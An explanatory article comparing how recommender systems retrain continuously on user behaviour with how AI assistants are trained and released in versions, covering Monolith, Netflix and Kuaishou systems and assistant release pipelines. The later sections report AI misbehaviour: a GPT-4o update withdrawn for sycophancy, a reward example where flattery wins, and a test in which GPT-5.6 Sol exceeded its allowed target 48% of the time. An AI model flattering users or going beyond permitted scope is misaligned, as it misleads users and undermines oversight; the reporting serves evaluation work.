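# Continuous updating of recommender systems and release-based training of AI assistants

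## What changes when a recommender or an assistant is updated?

Recommender systems and AI assistants both run on machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules. A recommender system picks the few items a person will see next from a large stock of existing items such as videos, songs, products or news posts. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude writes new text in reply to what a person types, and increasingly carries out tasks too. Companies update the two kinds of model on very different schedules. Operators of large recommenders retrain them on user behaviour daily or even by the minute. Developers of the leading assistants use release-based training, in which they train a model, test it and release it as a version that stays the same until the next one replaces it.

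A person scrolling through TikTok skips a cooking video after one second. Another asks an assistant to convert a recipe to metric units, sees that it has taken a cup to be 250 millilitres, and types that this is wrong because the recipe is American and an American cup holds about 237. Both people have reacted to what a system gave them, and what their reactions can affect depends on which parts of the system can change.

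### Weights, training and serving

Today's AI assistants use neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and together the weights determine the model's output for a given input. During training, an algorithm compares the model's outputs with a target and adjusts the weights when the outputs miss it. Recommenders also use neural networks, but they have an additional list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user and each video. Training adjusts these numbers too, so they are also weights, although each embedding belongs to a single user or video.

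Serving a model means running it for its users. The computer combines the model's weights with an input to produce an output. This doesn't require the weights to change, so a model can answer a billion requests and still have the same weights. If the weights stay the same, any difference between two answers comes from the input, apart from some randomness in how the model picks its words.

A recommender's input may include the person's viewing history, language and device, along with the videos it has to rank. An assistant's input includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or stored notes that the surrounding software adds. A company can therefore change what a system does by changing its input, without changing the model. Most generative AI systems in use do not update their weights while they run, according to S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026),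 and what people describe as learning on the job usually comes from material in the prompt.

### Where a skipped video goes

TikTok (2023) says its "For You" feed ranks videos by how likely a person is to be interested in them. Watching a longer video to the end is a strong signal, while being in the same country as the video's creator is a weak one. Skipping a video is an implicit signal. People can also give an explicit signal by long-pressing a video and choosing "Not Interested".

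Outsiders can measure the effects of these signals. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts in TikTok's mobile app. One account searched for cooking videos, watched the first 25 results, and then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those about cooking and skipping the rest. Cooking made up 44.5% of those 200 videos, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. The researchers then copied a cooking account's history to new accounts, each of which went through another 200 videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not Interested". The last share was not statistically distinguishable from that of an account with no cooking history.

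The change was often easy to undo. In a longer series of runs, some accounts went back to watching after 200 videos of skipping. In all five runs on cooking, four of five on fitness and two of five on sports betting, their feeds then held significantly more videos on the topic than the feeds of twin accounts that kept skipping.

The fresh accounts had never played the videos. The researchers only replayed to TikTok's servers the records that the app had sent for the original account, and the fresh accounts' feeds then contained about as much cooking as the original's. So the personalization (any adjustment of a system's behaviour to one user) follows the recorded history. An outside audit cannot determine how the system uses that record, but there are two ways, and a recommender can combine them. It can add a skip to the viewing history that the model receives as input the next time it ranks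 videos for that account. It can also use the skip as a training example, "this account, this video, skipped", to adjust the account's embedding, the video's embedding and the weights that all users share. Training on one person's skip also affects other users, because the system uses the same video embedding when it ranks the video for them. A single skip changes these numbers very little, but there are a great many skips, and new weights can arrive quickly. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender at TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, that receives new weights at intervals of minutes.

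### Where a correction goes

The message about the American cup immediately affects only the conversation it was sent in. It becomes part of the input for the next reply, so the assistant can redo the conversion with the right figure. A new conversation doesn't include that input.

Some assistants also have persistent memory. Software saves a note about the user, such as "bakes from American recipes", and adds it to the input of later conversations. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, compares this to a separate database that the model can consult like an attached file. Saving a note doesn't change the model's weights, and neither does telling the model in a chat that it did well.

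The developer may learn of the error too, if it collects such exchanges. It can then improve the software around the model, for instance by rewording the standing instructions or changing how the system looks things up, which helps every user without retraining. Or it can add the exchange, with many thousands of others, to the training data for a later version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes this process as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose users work with the frozen model for months before the developer gathers their feedback, trains a second version, then evaluates and releases it.

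### Four questions about any update

The same user reaction can thus affect a system in several ways, and saying that the system "learns from its users" does not specify which. These ways differ in what changes, for whom, how soon, and toward what.

An update changes either the model's input or its weights, and the difference matters most when something has gone wrong. Someone can delete a stored document or note that does harm, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern that training has built into the weights.

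A change to either the input or the weights can affect one user or everybody. New standing instructions change the input for all users at once, while a user's embedding is a set of weights that concerns only that person. For assistants, Dwarkesh Patel distinguishes updating one user's own copy of the weights from pooling all those copies back into the main model, which he thinks may be technically harder (*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026). Pooling also raises the problem of whose correction should count. A cup is 237 millilitres in an American recipe but 250 in an Australian one, so a correction that is right for one user can be wrong for another.

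The feedback delay is the time between a person's reaction and the resulting change in what the system does. It matters because of the feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape what people do, and what they do shapes its later outputs. When the delay is short, the person who skipped the video is still looking at the feed when it changes, and reacts again. An assistant's delay is longer, so someone who complained about an answer may have forgotten it by the time a version trained on the complaint comes out.

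Updates also differ in whether they push the system toward a measured objective. Training always does, since it works by improving a score. On a video feed, the score is based on predicted interest, which the system infers largely from what people watch, and that may differ from what they would choose on reflection. Adding a memory note involves no such score, because no process compares the replies with and without the note and keeps whichever pleased the user more. The contrast is only partial, however, because the model that reads the note was trained earlier, partly by rewarding replies that people rated highly.

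| Route of the reaction | What changes | For whom | How soon | Toward what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip enters the viewing history | Input | One user | Often within the same sitting | Predicted interest, through a model already trained on it |
| Skip becomes a training example | Weights, including embeddings | One user and, slightly, all | Minutes to about a day | Predicted interest |
| Correction stays in the conversation | Input | One user, one conversation | The next reply | No measured objective |
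| Correction becomes a memory note | Input | One user | Later conversations | No measured objective |
| Developer rewords the instructions | Input | All | When the developer ships the change | The developer's judgement, sometimes a test score |
| Developer trains a later version on feedback | Weights | All | Often months | A training score |

### The warning from social media feeds

These distinctions matter in a dispute about where assistants are heading. Many researchers want assistants capable of continual learning, which means updating their weights from experience after release while keeping their earlier abilities. Patel argued in 2025 that its absence was a major obstacle to AI that can do whole jobs. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied that people should be careful what they wish for.

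In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a mid-2025 post on Interconnects, Lambert observed that AI of this kind already exists in algorithmic feeds, which adapt by trial and error with the user. TikTok, for example, often identifies a person's core interests within minutes. He argued that an assistant is far more capable than a feed, and that people talk to it much as they would in private messages. Giving such a system "a rapid and personalized feedback loop back to some company owned AI system", he wrote, leads to dystopian outcomes. He would welcome continual learning if corporate incentives did not conflict with the user's interest, and he was open to models that run and learn on a person's own device. When Transformer quoted the warning in 2026, it presented social media algorithms as the only existing example of AI that learns continuously, though with the qualifier "kind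 of".

The objection is that an assistant with fixed weights lacks the fast feedback loop that makes feeds worrying, because the model does not train while it is talking to users. Patel considers this a waste. He estimates in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes into serving users, and says this work does almost nothing to improve the model. On this view, the record of social media is evidence about systems that retrain on behaviour by the minute, but it is a poor guide to a product whose weights change at each release.

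Release-based training has minor exceptions. The documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5, which Lambert quoted in *Interconnects* in August 2025, describes a router that decides which of several models will handle a request. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals from use, including when users switched models. This training changes which model answers but doesn't change the answering models' weights.

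The objection also applies to only part of Lambert's claim, because he was warning about what would happen if companies gave assistants such a loop. The fact that they mostly have not done so is evidence about how near the danger is, but not about how serious it would be. Memory is a harder point for both sides. In the mid-2025 post, Lambert recommended it as a safer substitute, since an assistant can refer back to past corrections without any change to its weights. By August he expected that longer inputs and better retrieval would soon make assistants look "indistinguishable from continual learning", and he repeated his warning in the same essay. If the behaviour does become indistinguishable, it is not obvious why the risk to the user should depend on where the information is stored. The best reason to think it does is the difference in objectives, since a note adds information, whereas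 training on a person's reactions pushes the model toward whatever produced the reactions the company wanted.

The comparison also matters for safety testing, whatever one thinks of social media. Because its weights are fixed, CodeBot will repeat a mistake on the same project after a hundred corrections. But fixed weights also mean that people use the same model that testers examined. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single static base model. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, has warned that earlier safety tests may stop being valid once a model keeps learning after release. In his August 2026 essay, Patel asked how useful pre-release checks would be if a company updated its base model every day from millions of work sessions. He suggested that governments inspect the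 companies monthly or quarterly instead.

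## How does a recommender keep training while people use it?

Operators of recommenders already routinely do the daily updating from live use that Patel imagines for assistants, because a recommender's predictions go out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues, who built ByteDance's Monolith, point out that the patterns of language barely change over centuries, whereas a person's interest can move from one topic to another within a minute. Engineers call such a shift in what a model has to predict "concept drift". The stock of items also changes. For example, a video uploaded this morning was not in yesterday's training data.

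An early measurement of how models go out of date comes from *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), which describes a click predictor for a site with over 750 million daily users and over a million advertisers. It combined decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, with logistic regression, a simple formula that turns weighted evidence into a probability. When the researchers trained on one day's data and tested on later days, the predictions got worse as the gap widened. Moving from weekly to daily training cut their error measure by about 1%. Because the trees took long to train, the researchers proposed rebuilding them every day or two and updating the logistic regression almost continuously. In a 2020 engineering post about its home timeline, Twitter warned that a model trained on data only a couple of days old could already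 be irrelevant.

Monolith works on a shorter timescale than either, and its designers published enough detail to follow a single reaction through it.

### The route of one click

Suppose a person taps on an ad for running shoes. When the system chose that ad, it recorded the features behind the choice, such as the identities of the person and the ad. The tap goes into a separate log, which holds only user actions. Training needs both the features and the outcome, so a program called the joiner matches the two records using a key unique to each request. The result is a training example that combines the recorded features with the fact that the person tapped.

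Records can reach the joiner out of order, and some actions come very late. A person may buy the shoes several days after seeing the ad. Keeping every ad's features in fast memory for that long would take far too much space, so the joiner moves them to disk after a certain time. When an action arrives, the joiner searches memory first and then the disk. The purchase still becomes a training example, but its feedback delay is several days, no matter how often the servers exchange weights.

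An ignored ad is harder to label because no event shows that a person has decided not to tap. If the system stops waiting for a tap too soon, it will record a slow buyer as uninterested, but if it waits too long, the example will be stale before the system can train on it. Liu and colleagues do not say how long Monolith waits.

Ignored ads also vastly outnumber tapped ones. To keep the few positive examples from being swamped, Monolith uses negative sampling, training on only some of the negative examples. This inflates the predicted tap rate by a calculable amount. If people tap on 1 ad in 100, the odds of a tap are 1 to 99. If training uses every tapped ad but only a tenth of the ignored ones, the odds in the training data are 1 to 9.9, and an accurate model of that data will predict an average tap rate of about 9%.

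Monolith corrects for this when it serves the model, using the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of a tap. Training on a fraction r of the negatives raises the log-odds by ln(1/r), so the serving system subtracts the same amount. In the example that is ln 10, or about 2.3, which turns odds of 1 to 9.9 back into 1 to 99. A system that only ranked ads by their chance of a tap could skip this step, because the same shift for every ad doesn't change their order. But when advertisers pay by the click, the expected income from showing an ad is the bid multiplied by the probability, so a probability nine times too high would make the income estimate nine times too high.

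The finished examples go into a third queue. Training machines take examples from it, fetch the weights they need from a set of training servers, and send back adjustments, as the diagrams of Liu and colleagues show. A separate set of serving servers holds the weights used to answer live requests, and Monolith copies new weights to them at intervals. Once the updated weights are copied, the tap on the running shoes can affect what people see.

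The same queue also feeds long-term storage for batch retraining, a slower method that engineers use when they change the model's design and need to train the new version on past data. A model in Monolith therefore starts with one pass through stored examples, then keeps training from the stream once it is in use.

Monolith creates an embedding for a person or item only after the identifier has appeared a certain number of times, because a few examples aren't enough to train one well. The first few people to ignore a new ad may therefore have no effect on the ad's own embedding, because it doesn't have one yet. Monolith also deletes embeddings that have been inactive for too long.

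### Why updates every minute are affordable

ByteDance's production models are usually several terabytes. Copying a whole model to the servers that answer requests takes a while, and those servers would need room for both the old and new versions to keep running during the copy. Monolith avoids most of this by sending only what has changed.

Engineers call embeddings sparse parameters because each training example uses only a few of them, while the weights of the shared neural network are dense parameters because every example uses them all. Embeddings make up most of a recommender's size, but only a small share of people and items appear in the training data in any short period. Monolith keeps a list of the embeddings that training has updated since the last transfer and sends only those, every few minutes.

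Liu and colleagues give an example in which 100,000 embeddings change in one minute. Each embedding has 1,024 numbers of 4 bytes each, or about 4 kilobytes in total, so sending all the changed embeddings means transferring about 400 megabytes. A two-terabyte model would be about 5,000 times that size.

Every batch of examples changes the whole dense network a little, so Monolith can't send only the parts that changed. It sends the whole network once a day, preferably when traffic is lowest, such as at midnight. In between, the serving servers combine fresh embeddings with a network that may be a day old. The engineers noticed no obvious loss from this mismatch. They attribute this to the dense weights moving more slowly than the embeddings, because the network is trained on so much data with momentum, a technique that carries part of each adjustment over into the next ones.

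The tap on the running shoes therefore changes some of the network's weights sooner than others. It can change the embeddings of the person and the ad within minutes, but it doesn't affect the weights that represent how people and ads match in general until the daily transfer.

Frequent backups mattered less than the engineers had expected. They save a copy of the training servers once a day, so a server that fails loses up to a day of learning. In their illustration, 1,000 servers each have a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, which means one failure about every ten days. With 15 million daily users spread evenly over the servers, each failure loses a day's feedback from about 15,000 people. This shows only that a system can tolerate stale weights for one user in a thousand, not that stale weights are harmless in general.

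### What do fresher weights gain?

Liu and colleagues measured the benefit with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad higher than a randomly chosen ignored one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

Their first test used seven days of public ad-click data from the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days and split the last two into 10, 50 or 100 consecutive pieces, to imitate sending out new weights about every 5 hours, every hour or every 30 minutes. The model predicted the clicks in each piece before training on it. They compared it with a model trained only on the first five days.

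| Interval between updates | AUC with online training | AUC with batch training only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

With half-hourly updates, the model put 37 more pairs in the right order out of every 10,000. Updating every 5 hours was enough to get most of that gain. Shortening the interval from 5 hours to 1 hour corrected another 12 pairs, and shortening it to 30 minutes corrected only 2 more. On these figures, the gains shrink quickly as updates become more frequent, though Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible. They did not test intervals shorter than half an hour on this data, or include a model retrained once a day, which would have been the natural comparison.

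In the second test, the team compared online and batch training on live traffic for seven days, using one of ByteDance's advertising models. Online training improved the AUC by between 14.0% and 18.1% each day, roughly 28 to 36 times the best Criteo improvement of about 0.5%. That gain is also large by industry standards. In *GenPage*, which describes a new model for Netflix's homepage, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that an extra stage of training raised one of the model's AUC scores from 91 to 92. They say a single change to a mature system rarely achieves that much.

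Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. They give neither model's AUC, so it isn't clear what the percentages are relative to. If they are relative gains over the batch model's AUC, that AUC can't have been above about 85 on the day of the 18.1% gain, because the online model's would then have passed 100. They also don't report how old the batch model was or how often ByteDance retrained it. A model that had gone a week without new data would be a much weaker baseline than one trained the night before. New ads may account for part of the gain, since a batch model has no trained embedding for an ad that appeared after its last training run, but this can't be checked from the published results.

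Both experiments support online training over batch training, but neither isolates the benefit of Monolith's best-known feature, updating every minute instead of every hour.

### Reacting before any weight changes

Even if a recommender's weights are updated every few minutes, someone scrolling through a feed can see many videos between updates. Changes to the model's input can affect recommendations sooner. For example, when a user skips a video, the system can add the skip to the viewing history that the model uses to choose the next videos.

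Netflix's GenPage uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to build the homepage a few rows at a time. Before it generates the next rows, the software adds to its input the rows already on the page and what the person did with them. Training updates the weights only once a day, so changes to the page during an evening have to come from the input. In a live test, Wang and colleagues saw recent actions quickly affect the recommendations that followed. After a day or two the effect faded, and the recommendations again mainly reflected the person's long-term tastes.

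Improving the model's input also increased its accuracy more than enlarging the model did. Making the model about seven and a half times larger reduced its training error by roughly 1.3%, whereas adding and better encoding information about the person and the request reduced it by around 6.9%. Wang and colleagues note that the two studies are not strictly comparable, because the second covers the whole history of the input's design.

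The two fast paths supply different information. If an obscure football team wins a cup final, clips of the match may appear within the hour. When someone watches two of them, the system can use the input path to recommend more football to that person immediately. But the person's history doesn't show which of the new clips are good. For that, the system needs other people's reactions, which can reach the model through training, as they do in Monolith, or as running statistics in the input. *LiveForesighter* (2025) describes a live-stream recommender at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that uses both methods. Its input features include a sequence of statistics, and the company sends new weights to the live system after just a few training steps.

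Engineers also decide which reactions go into the input. Netflix has built another recommender, GenRec, on a language model, and it receives a person's viewing history as text. Long histories take a lot of computation to process, so Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, cut the text from about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to about 1,700 with almost no loss of accuracy, partly by leaving out recent events that carry little information, such as very short plays. A film that someone abandons after a minute may therefore not appear in the input, though GenRec's training data can still include it as feedback.

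### From once a day to every few minutes

Other companies' schedules range from daily to nearly continuous, and most use some form of incremental training. *Inherit4Rec* (2026) gives a compact formula for it:

C(t+1) = U(C(t); B(t+1))

Here C(t) is the checkpoint at time t, B(t+1) is the next batch of user interactions, and U is the training procedure. The checkpoint contains the weights and the state of the training process, such as the optimizer's running statistics, so training can resume from the same point. Each new model is thus the previous one trained further on recent data. A time step can be a day or a few minutes.

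Wang and colleagues at Netflix consider it far too expensive to retrain a large transformer from scratch every day, so they occasionally run a big training pass over a long stretch of history, with a small update every day in between. The daily update mixes the latest day's data with a sample of older data to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through new training. New titles get a placeholder embedding until the model has some data on them. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Netflix pretrained another model from scratch every month and fine-tuned it every day.

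Kuaishou updates its models more often than Netflix does. *TAGR* (2026) describes Kuaishou's advertising system for live streams, which serves over 400 million daily users. The system trains continually on small batches and periodically sends the results to the serving machines. Much of the difference in schedule is probably because a film can stay on Netflix for years, while a live stream may end before a daily update includes any data from it.

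Some designs update the model at several speeds. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (late 2025) proposes LiveUpdate, a system that trains the model on the machines that serve it, using their idle capacity. These machines make small local adjustments within the hour. Every hour they take a full set of weights from the main training cluster, because their local copies would otherwise drift too far from the cluster's version. Full retraining happens after days or weeks, if the engineers change something fundamental such as the architecture.

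*Rec-Distill* (2026) describes a way to learn from a model that is too expensive to serve to users directly. This large teacher model scores new user interactions as they arrive and puts the scores in fast storage. A smaller student model trains on them minutes later and makes the recommendations users see.

### Does pretraining bring recommenders closer to assistants?

Recommenders are starting to resemble language models, and some are language models. Meta's Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) is the foundation model, a large general model that other models draw on, behind ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2025) describes training GEM on thousands of GPUs, at the scale of a large language model, and then transferring what it has learned to other models. Meta (2026) reports that the computation used to train GEM quadrupled over the following year.

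Larger training runs could push recommenders toward the release-based training used for AI assistants, because a company that spends a lot on one run has a reason to use the result for a long time. The dense part of the model also grows, and Monolith's method of sending only the embeddings that changed doesn't reduce the amount of data sent for dense weights.

So far, though, large models have not ended frequent updating. According to BestMediaInfo's *Inside GEM, Meta’s ads foundation model that boosts conversions*, Meta says GEM's design supports continuous online training. Transferring dense weights is not necessarily a problem either. GenPage's roughly 200 million weights take up 400 megabytes at two bytes each, the same as one minute of updates in the Monolith example. At that size, 10 billion weights would take up 20 gigabytes, a small fraction of a multi-terabyte embedding table.

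Kuaishou's OneRec combines pretraining with training on live data. It generates recommendations much as a language model generates text, but it outputs a series of codes that identify a video. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), a version with 0.9 billion weights needs about 100 billion pretraining examples, and the company's system processes 18 billion a day, so pretraining takes less than a week. Kuaishou then post-trains the model on real-time data. At this stage, the system discards the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play times and makes smaller adjustments than in pretraining, so that new data refines the model without changing it drastically.

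OneRec-V2, the successor to Kuaishou's OneRec, also trains on people's reactions to its own recommendations. It scores a video by how long a person played it, compared with other videos of similar length that the same person had watched. Videos in the top quarter count as successes, and a "dislike" counts as a failure. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of whether such on-policy data (data produced by the model being trained) was better than data from the older recommender. OneRec was by then handling a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic, which was enough to run the test. The engineers trained two versions on about the same number of examples and compared both with the first OneRec. The version trained only on the older system's data increased time spent in the main app by 0.17%, but reduced video views by 0.9% and comments by 5%. The version whose training data included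 OneRec's own recommendations increased time spent by 0.23%, views by 0.7% and comments by 6.4%.

Training a recommender in live use has an advantage, but as the model handles more traffic, its own choices increasingly determine what it can learn from. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may degenerate if it repeatedly trains on pages that its earlier versions produced.

Netflix's GenRec comes closest to the way developers build assistants. Netflix first trains an open language model on its catalogue and its members' behaviour, then trains the resulting model specifically to rank titles. It repeats the second phase more often than the first. When the first-phase model was new, the second phase improved ranking accuracy by 35 to 50%. Two weeks later, the improvement was about 80%. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the value of the second phase and partly to the first-phase model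 going stale as popular titles and members' interests changed. If the finished ranker stayed equally accurate over those two weeks, the first-phase model's accuracy must have dropped by 17 to 25%.

A recommender left unchanged for several months after release would have the same problem. So pretraining has changed how companies build recommenders more than how often they update them. Companies can update the large base model less often, but they still have to frequently update some component built on top of it.

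Large models do slow down the input path. Kuaishou's OneReason is a language model that reasons about a person's interests before it recommends anything, and it is too slow and expensive to run while someone waits. According to the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), Kuaishou instead runs the model on recent behaviour in the background, every day or every hour, and stores its suggestions. When the person opens the app, a ranking model combines these with suggestions from the faster OneRec. If no stored suggestions are ready, the app uses OneRec alone. Kuaishou trains OneReason's weights daily on user logs, so they are about as up to date as GenPage's. But unlike GenPage, or an assistant in a conversation, OneReason can't respond to something the person did ten seconds ago.

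The slow suggestions still raised revenue by 4.5% in a ten-day trial on 5% of the traffic in one advertising business. Revenue rose by 8.2% when OneRec also received OneReason's output as part of its input.

Trials like this one also differ from the tests an assistant undergoes before release. Netflix tested GenPage on live users for 14 days. If the daily updates ran throughout, as the design intends, those users were served by about fourteen successive sets of weights. Such a trial is used to approve a procedure for producing weights, and later sets go live without a two-week trial of their own.

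## How does a new version of an AI assistant reach its users?

Developers of AI assistants test the exact weights they release, unlike Netflix with GenPage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the steps of a release in order. The company published it after withdrawing an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

### From pretraining to rollout

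The first step is pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token in a collection of text. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the text contained more than 10 trillion tokens, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a passage of text but hasn't yet learned to behave as an assistant.

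Post-training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate ideal replies written by people or earlier models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies to a prompt, the developer scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The second stage suits user feedback better because it needs only judgements of replies, which users make in large numbers, rather than well-written examples.

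OpenAI's reward signals cover such things as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The company doesn't give the formula that combines them. The simplest would be a weighted sum:

R = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + …

Each r is the score from one signal, and each c sets how much that signal counts. Suppose an accurate reply scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for popularity, while a more flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8. Training favours the accurate reply if only correctness counts, but it favours the flattering one if both signals count equally, because the totals are then 1.3 and 1.5. Adding a signal can therefore change what the model learns even if the existing signals stay the same.

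For each GPT-4o update, engineers tested many small changes to post-training separately, then combined them into one candidate. OpenAI put the candidate through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations ran it on stored questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat.
- Expert trials had experienced staff talk to it at length and judge how it felt to use.
- Safety evaluations looked mainly for help it might give to a malicious user. The most capable models also faced tests for severe risks such as bioweapons, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.
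- A small A/B test gave the candidate to a few users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those for the existing model.

If the results are good enough, the rollout begins. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached everyone over a Thursday and Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An automatic alarm can also trigger a rollback. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew a new version of a smaller model, o4-mini, within a week because monitoring software had detected more replies with content flags.

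Documents from 2026 describe the same order, with more testing before release. Anthropic describes pretraining, then "substantial post-training", then a long series of tests. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another model check them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. One was flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, which OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for in April 2025. Google DeepMind publishes an overview of how it designed and evaluated each model, and may revise the overview when the model changes.

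Problems with one version also become tests for the next. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) that it had found in earlier testing. It also built a new test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test measures whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

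A developer may release a model despite a worrying test result. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, and released it with safeguards. Rollouts of the most capable models have also become more gradual. GPT-5.6 began as a preview. According to 9to5Mac, GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organizations a few days before paying users got it, because OpenAI had put its hacking abilities in the highest risk category.

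### How often do new versions come out?

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, about one every ten weeks. The table shows releases in 2026, with the day of the month in brackets.

The release dates for Anthropic's models come from its *Model deprecations*, which lists the earliest day the company may retire each model. For Claude Fable 5, that day is exactly a year after the release date in *Claude Fable 5*, so the other models' release dates are calculated by subtracting a year from their earliest retirement dates. This gives 1 September for Fable 5.1, which matches Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's dates come from its release notes, from the copies in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, and, for GPT-6 Astra, from the summary of its training data.

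| 2026 | Anthropic, new models | OpenAI, new models | OpenAI, updates under an existing name |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | | | GPT-5.2 Instant (22, system prompt only) |
| February | Opus 4.6 (5), Sonnet 4.6 (17) | GPT-5.3-Codex (5) | GPT-5.2 Instant (10) |
| March | | GPT-5.3 Instant (3), GPT-5.4 Thinking (5), GPT-5.4 mini (18) | GPT-5.3 Instant (16) |
| April | Opus 4.7 (16) | | |
| May | Opus 4.8 (28) | | GPT-5.5 Instant (28) |
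| June | Fable 5 (9), Sonnet 5 (30) | | |
| July | Opus 5 (24) | GPT-5.6 Sol (9) | |
| September | Fable 5.1 (1), Opus 5.5 (22), Sonnet 5.5 (28) | GPT-6 Astra (3) | |
| October | Haiku 5.5 (7) | GPT-6.1 Terra (26) | GPT-6 in ChatGPT (29) |
| November | Fable 5.2 (9) | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17) | |

The median interval between new models is 21 days for Anthropic and 26 for OpenAI. OpenAI's median falls to 19 days if we also count its updates to existing models, except the one that changed only the system prompt. The OpenAI figures are approximate because the release notes have no launch entry for some models, such as GPT-5.5. Google releases models at a similar pace. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives seven dates between February and October for the general-purpose Gemini models, with a median interval of 32 days, although some cards may show the date of a later revision.

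These medians mix large and small models, so they overstate how often any one user gets a new version. Someone who always used Anthropic's latest Opus model waited 70, 42, 57 and then 60 days for the next one. Those waits are not much shorter than GPT-4o's ten weeks. Most of the apparent acceleration comes from developers running several lines of models at once.

Users also can't tell from a new version number how much of the training is new. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) make the same statement about those models, as does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) about Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which followed three months later, is "based on Gemini 3 Pro", according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini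 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), so it was made by further training an existing model.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic builds its new models on earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls the model an upgrade to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists "Not applicable" where it should name any model that Opus 5 builds on. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the same cutoff, January 2026, for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which came out over a period of eight weeks. These three may share a base model, but Anthropic could also have pretrained separate models on the same data.

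Two models with different names can share weights. Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, has the same weights as Fable 5. Anthropic says the difference is that Fable 5 has extra safeguards.

### Where users' reactions enter

Developers use ratings, comparisons, conversations and usage measures at different points in the process. Ratings can become a reward signal, as in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Users don't see the replies a model writes during training, so the signal presumably came from a second model trained on past ratings to predict which replies people would like.

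Later, in the A/B test, the company uses comparisons and usage measures to help decide whether to release the candidate. This decision doesn't change the candidate's weights. But over many releases it can have an effect similar to training, because if a company always keeps the version that users prefer and builds the next one from it, users' preferences shape the whole series.

Companies can train their models on users' conversations. OpenAI may train on what individuals do in products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, unless they opt out. Anthropic uses chats and coding sessions if the user has sent feedback about them or allowed their use. It may also use data from its own employees' work with versions that are never released to the public, so it gets some reactions before it releases a model. Gemini 3 Pro's training data also includes user interactions, subject to Google's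 policies and users' settings, according to the model card quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025).

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on a consumer's chats only if that person had opted in. Since then, it has been able to use them unless the person opts out, as Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* explains. Anthropic still describes such chats as data that users have "explicitly permitted" for training, although the setting is on by default. According to ConductAtlas, the privacy policy in force since January 2026 lets the company train on conversations that people submit as feedback or that it flags for safety review, even if they have opted out.

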